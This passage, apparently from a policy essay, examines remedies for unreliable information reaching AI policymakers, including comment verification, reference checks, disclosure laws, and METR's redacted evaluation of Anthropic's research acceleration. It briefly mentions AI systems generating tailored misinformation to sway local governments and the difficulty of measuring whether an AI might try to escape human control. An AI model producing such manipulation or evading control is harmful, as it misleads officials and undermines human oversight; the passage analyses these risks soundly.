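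The more worried side has no better evidence about officials. Baird and colleagues say the research on organisations is thinner than the research on individuals or society. They mention AI systems that generate tailored climate misinformation to influence local governments, but give no data on whether any council changed a decision because of it. The experiments on real officials can't settle the question either, because they weren't designed to measure the harm falsehoods do.

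## Ways to keep decision-makers' information reliable

Nobody has measured how much false information reaches the officials who make decisions about AI, but several remedies, such as spending a day checking an office's references, take so little effort that suspecting a problem is reason enough to adopt them. Each remedy blocks only some kinds of bad information, and a few also make it harder for honest people to get a hearing.

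### Changing the environment or the reader

Anderau considers whether people in an epistemic flood could protect themselves by leaving social media, or by following fewer accounts and checking everything they read. Anderau thinks this is too much to expect, because some people need social media for work, and anyone who leaves while everyone else stays also loses useful information. Agency officials have even less choice, since they can't ignore public comments.

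Anderau prefers epistemic environmentalism, which the philosopher Shane Ryan set out in 2018. Ryan compares bad information to pollution and holds institutions as well as individuals responsible for cleaning it up. On this view, an agency with a flooded docket should change how the docket works before it trains its staff in critical thinking.

The philosopher Neil Levy has defended the idea at greatest length. In *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, Levy (2025) defines it as the thesis that the best way to improve people's beliefs is to work on their environment, not on their reasoning skills or intellectual virtues. In his 2021 book *Bad Beliefs*, he argues that people who reject climate science usually reason well from what they hear but trust the wrong people. He also denies that such people lack respect for the truth, in *It's our epistemic environment, not our attitude toward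 truth, that matters*.

Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, agree that improving the environment works better than lecturing individuals. But they read Levy's account of deference as saying that it is rational to believe your own group's authorities without question, and they object that this would make rationality too easy. In one of Levy's examples, 19th-century explorers dismissed indigenous people's advice about food that could have saved their lives. Simpson and Handfield point out that the explorers did defer to others, for example about navigation, but only to their own side. They also make the practical objection that building a trustworthy environment takes many people who are willing to question authorities.

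Levy replies that they have misread the book. People automatically consider whether a speaker is competent, has a reason to mislead them and is saying something plausible, so they never defer uncritically. They develop these abilities as they grow up, and Levy thinks training can improve them only slightly. Levy also wants experts to dissent within their own narrow field and rely on others outside it.

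After this reply, the two sides disagree mainly about how much training helps. The experiments on officials partly support both sides. Economists read the tables better than their colleagues, but they still did worse when the tables were about the minimum wage than when they were about skin cream. Gadsby, in *Bad Beliefs*, raises a separate objection to Levy, that false beliefs also come from automatic processes unrelated to deference. The Danish councillors who misread accurate figures about private schools fit this description, because there was no false testimony to remove.

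Simpson and Handfield's practical objection seems right about government offices. South Africa's false references passed through several layers of review in which each person apparently trusted the one before. Even when colleagues have good reason to trust each other, an office can still need one person whose job is to question their work.

### The case against simply removing falsehoods

Deleting false content is the most direct way to clean up an information environment. Keith Raymond Harris, in *Social Evidence Tampering and the Epistemology of Content Moderation* (2024), accepts that this has benefits on social media. Fewer people see the falsehoods, and genuine videos and news reports become better evidence when there are fewer fakes among them.

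Removing false posts also has drawbacks. Readers who know that moderators delete false posts may be more likely to believe the ones moderators miss. Researchers have already seen this "implied truth effect" with warning labels. Some people also move to less moderated sites, where misinformation is more concentrated.

Harris worries mainly about apparent agreement among experts. Suppose most experts correctly say that a drug doesn't work against a virus, a few disagree, and a platform removes the dissenters. Readers then see unanimous experts, but they would see the same thing if the platform had hidden a serious dispute.

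Expert agreement is weaker evidence when moderators would hide dissent. As a hypothetical example, if experts appear unanimous 90% of the time when a claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 9. If moderators would hide the dissent in half of the cases where experts disagree, the percentages rise to 95% and 55%, and the ratio falls to about 1.7. This happens even if every post the moderators actually removed was false, because readers can't check that.

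For a public agency, Harris's argument supports leaving suspicious comments in the public file and explaining why staff did not count them. Anyone who suspects the agency of silencing opponents can then read what it set aside. Harris doesn't conclude that platforms should never remove anything.

### Verifying who sent a comment

A website that collects public comments can email each commenter a link and accept the comment only after someone clicks it. This stops a campaign from using a resident's real email address without permission. It does little against invented residents, or against impersonators who pair a real name with a new address, because anyone can create email addresses in bulk. Checking a phone number or a government identity document would catch more fabrications.

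Stronger checks also keep out more genuine commenters. An engineer who wants to warn a regulator about an employer's AI system may be afraid to give their name, and some residents lack suitable identity documents. The agency would also have to store the identity data safely. One compromise is to let anyone comment but count only verified people in the totals. Staff would still see anonymous warnings and could judge them by their content.

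Agencies can also contact supposed senders after receiving messages to check that they sent them. The California air district emailed 172 supposed senders after the CiviClick campaign and heard back from five. If it had reached 60 randomly chosen senders and all had confirmed their messages, it could have been about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the emails were fake. A batch with 5% fakes would pass that test only 4.6% of the time (0.95^60). At the district's response rate of about 3%, getting 60 answers would have taken more than 2,000 emails, and the people who answered might not have been typical of all senders.

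Telephoning people would probably get more answers. Requiring any company that submits comments in bulk to keep proof of each person's consent, and to produce a random sample of it on request, would be even cheaper. A dishonest company could forge the proof, but it would then be lying directly to a public body. There is little direct evidence on how much any of these checks reduces fabrication.

### Weighing arguments instead of counting comments

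Staff can reduce the influence of fabricated comments by grouping comments by the points they make and answering each point once, instead of counting comments. That way, 10,000 copies of a letter carry no more weight than one. US agencies already have a legal reason to do this, because courts expect them to respond to significant points rather than follow the majority.

Staff usually need software to group thousands of comments, and it may group an unusual warning with a common complaint. Suppose a tool sets aside 10,000 comments as duplicates, and 50 of them contain something new. Staff who read 200 of the set-aside comments at random have a 63% chance of finding at least one of the 50, and those who read 600 have a 95% chance. A few days of reading would therefore show whether the tool was losing important material.

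This method can also be overwhelmed, and language models make that easier. A campaign that once sent the same letter 10,000 times can now send hundreds of distinct technical objections, each of which needs an answer. Wagner described well-funded participants doing something similar to US regulators long before chatbots existed. An agency could promise a full reply only to the ten points each participant ranks highest, though courts might reject a limit that left a serious objection unanswered.

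Elected boards represent residents, so they have good reason to care how many people hold a view. A board that wants to know what residents think should poll a random sample of them. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and a campaign cannot add responses to a properly drawn sample, however many emails it sends. Broockman and Skovron cite an experiment in which a single poll changed how legislators voted. Polls do cost money, and their wording can bias the answers.

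### Checking every reference before publication

South Africa's draft AI policy had 39 references apart from the submissions it listed, and six of them were false. The government is now spending most of a year on a new draft. At ten minutes each, someone could have looked up all 39 references in six and a half hours. Even a spot check of ten random references would have had an 85% chance of including at least one of the false ones.

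The checker should open each source rather than just search for its title, because an invented title may appear online in other documents that copied it. The next step is to read enough of the source to see whether it supports the sentence that cites it. This takes longer, but it would catch misquotations and real papers cited for claims they don't contain.

Neither step would have protected Congress from the MIT materials study, because the paper existed and the briefing reported it accurately. The Congressional Research Service's quick correction did help. An office can prepare for similar cases by keeping a dated list of the studies behind each recommendation and looking them up again just before the decision. The list would also show which findings about AI had become too old to use.

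### Disclosing who paid

An official who knows that one client paid for twenty posts can treat them as one opinion, but US law often doesn't require the client to be disclosed. The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act covers professional lobbyists who contact officials, but not campaigns that urge the public to contact them. The House of Representatives asks outside witnesses about money from governments, including foreign ones, but doesn't require them to list corporate donors.

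Legislators could close part of this gap without a new law by asking every witness and briefer to state on a form who paid for their work. The form would be more useful if it also asked for the original source of any large payment, because the answer might otherwise name only an intermediary. For example, the one labelled advertisement in the Urban Legend campaigns named Build American AI, but readers still had to find out for themselves who funded that group.

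Forced disclosure can hurt people with unpopular views. In 1958 the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, because members whose names became public faced violence and the loss of their jobs. A rule that covers only large payments would reduce this danger, but would not remove it for a controversial group with one main backer.

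It is also unclear how much disclosure would change readers' minds. Telling people that an AI model wrote a message didn't make it less persuasive, and a line about funding might have just as little effect. Disclosure is most useful to people who know how to use it, such as a committee analyst deciding how many independent sources support a claim. Payment is a good reason to discount an endorsement, but an argument can be sound even if someone was paid to make it.

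### Releasing data on removed accounts

When a platform announces that it has removed a foreign network, outsiders need its posts to judge whether the network mattered. DiResta reports that the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of such networks between 2019 and 2024, many of them using data from the platforms. A platform could see login patterns and internet addresses, which might show that a network operated from China. The researchers could follow the network across several platforms and look for evidence of who ran it. They confirmed the platform's account of the network in some cases but not others.

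This remedy mainly limits exaggerated claims about fake posts, such as the inflated counts that followed X's announcement about Chinese accounts. It does little to stop the posts themselves.

Companies also catch more when they share what they know. DiResta notes that Stanford researchers found dozens of accounts, including 81 linked to China, still active on X after Meta had identified them. Nearly three months passed between OpenAI's report on the data center posts and X's announcement.

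DiResta helped run the Stanford programme and so has a personal interest in its reputation, but anyone can read the published analyses. The main practical drawback is the risk to privacy, because platforms sometimes mistake real people for fake accounts and would then hand over those people's posts. The political consequences have been more serious. Congressional investigators accused the researchers of helping to censor Americans, and the Stanford group closed. A law could make the practice less dependent on a company's goodwill. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers data for studying risks to society.

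### Independent tests and shared summaries

Officials can't easily check a company's description of its own AI model, so it helps if someone else tests the model. The UK AI Security Institute tests models' hacking ability, which gives ministers a source of information other than the developer. This testing prevents companies from reporting results selectively, at least on the subjects the testers choose. Officials still have to ask whether a score supports the claim based on it, as Salaudeen and colleagues advise.

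Testers need access to models, and developers usually decide how much to give. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, had ten business days to run its own tests for a September 2026 assessment of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all of this, so readers can take it into account.

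The *International AI Safety Report* helps with the volume of research, because its experts review it once on behalf of many governments. A faulty study is less likely to get past that review than past one analyst's search. But if the experts make a mistake, many governments will repeat it, and agreement among officials who all cite the report isn't independent confirmation. An annual edition also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition came out in February, two months before any model had beaten even the UK institute's small test network. Shorter updates between editions, like the two published in late 2025, are a sensible way to reduce the delay.

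### What the law makes developers disclose

California and the European Union now require the largest AI developers to disclose more about their models, and New York will soon do the same. These rules mainly address the problem of developers leaving out information. In models of the kind of selective sharing tobacco companies practiced, such omission is the hardest problem for readers to solve alone.

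California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report when they release a new model. They must tell the state's emergency services office about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must say what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

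New York's amended RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody can yet say how well it works. It imposes similar duties on developers, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to give the Commission unredacted safety reports on the riskiest models, except where national security law requires redactions.

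The code lets regulators see commercial secrets without publishing them. The public therefore depends on regulators' judgment, and regulators need staff who can understand what they receive. If every developer sends hundreds of pages for each model, the disclosure rules could themselves flood regulators with information. It would help to require a short summary of the main risks in a common format, and to fine developers that bury those risks.

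Neither state law requires developers to hire an outside tester. Britain is still debating whether the law should require safety testing before release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (September 2026) included this question.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

Even an evaluator with far more access than usual may be unable to publish its best evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing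 power, staffing and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, without the additional help from AI, the company would have improved its models at about 1.2 times the earlier pace.

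The main evidence METR could publish was an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR's published list of what it couldn't describe includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between improving its models' abilities and making them safe. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this question.

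Readers who trust METR should therefore adopt an estimate close to its own, while other readers have only a benchmark index that is consistent with both a slight acceleration and a near tripling. METR's judgment is still evidence, because METR saw the hidden material and had little obvious reason to exaggerate. But readers can't inspect that material, so the weight of the judgment depends on METR's reputation.

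METR's reputation for independence has some support. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

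Access also exposed an omission that readers of the public report could not have found. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, considered it more likely too high than too low, and added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, but officials could not tell from it how close the company was to a factor of 2.

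There are also reasons for caution. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The terms also vary between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing. In November METR at least had the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

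Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends giving evaluators deep access and letting them publish their reasoning and conclusions, on the grounds that making some safety information public would help malicious actors or competitors. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, doubts that this can work yet, arguing that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant can certify a company's accounts without publishing every invoice because accountants largely agree on how to read invoices. Where experts don't agree on the method, outsiders need to see the evidence to argue about what it means.

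OpenAI, like Anthropic, limits access. It signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic asking for the unredacted METR report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December and wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason for not publishing material does not justify withholding it from a committee that can read it in private.

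Byrne's proposal would help Anthropic's competitors only if the document leaked. Its value would depend on whether the committee could bring in technical experts, since even METR and Anthropic's own researchers find several interpretations of the evidence plausible. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full report.

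### How much proof to wait for

Even with every remedy in place, officials will have to act on incomplete evidence or decide to wait. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that AI policy should follow from scientific evidence and careful analysis rather than hype or speculation. They also want governments to help produce that evidence, for example by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith.

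Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell accept that evidence matters but warn that calls for more of it can be used to delay regulation. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research whenever regulation came close. Evidence about AI is also lopsided, because companies hold much of it and familiar harms are easier to document than new ones. Casper and his colleagues propose 15 goals for rules that would make more evidence available, including incident reports and independent risk assessments.

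The two papers agree on many practical measures and differ mainly in emphasis. One puts more emphasis on the risk of basing rules on weak evidence, while the other is more concerned with that weakness being used as an excuse not to regulate.

A flood makes both worries more serious. If officials act only on confirmed claims, like the strict office in the earlier example, anyone can delay a rule by adding material for them to check. This strengthens Casper and colleagues' case. But officials who accept whatever they haven't refuted, like the lenient office, may regulate dangers that don't exist, as Bommasani and colleagues would expect.

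How much evidence a decision requires depends on the consequences of a mistake. Suppose a rule would cost $10 million and prevent $100 million in harm if the danger is real. The rule is worth adopting if the chance of that exceeds 10%. An official who starts at 5% and reads a trustworthy warning with a likelihood ratio of 4.5 moves to 19% and should adopt the rule. If half of all such warnings are fabrications, the ratio drops to about 1.6 and the official reaches only 7.7%, so the rule no longer looks worthwhile, even though the danger may be just as real.

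Now suppose the official could first spend $1 million on a disclosure rule that would settle whether the danger exists. There is a 7.7% chance that it does, and the main rule would then save $90 million after its own cost. The expected gain is about $6.9 million, or $5.9 million after paying for the disclosure rule. That is better than doing nothing and better than adopting the main rule immediately, which would lose $2.3 million on average.

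In this example, the evidence is too weak for the expensive rule but easily strong enough for the rule that produces better evidence. Both papers could support that choice. The calculation assumes that action on the harm can wait until the answer arrives and that the disclosure settles the question. If the company may redact the parts that matter, the official could pay the $1 million and still have an estimate of 7.7%.
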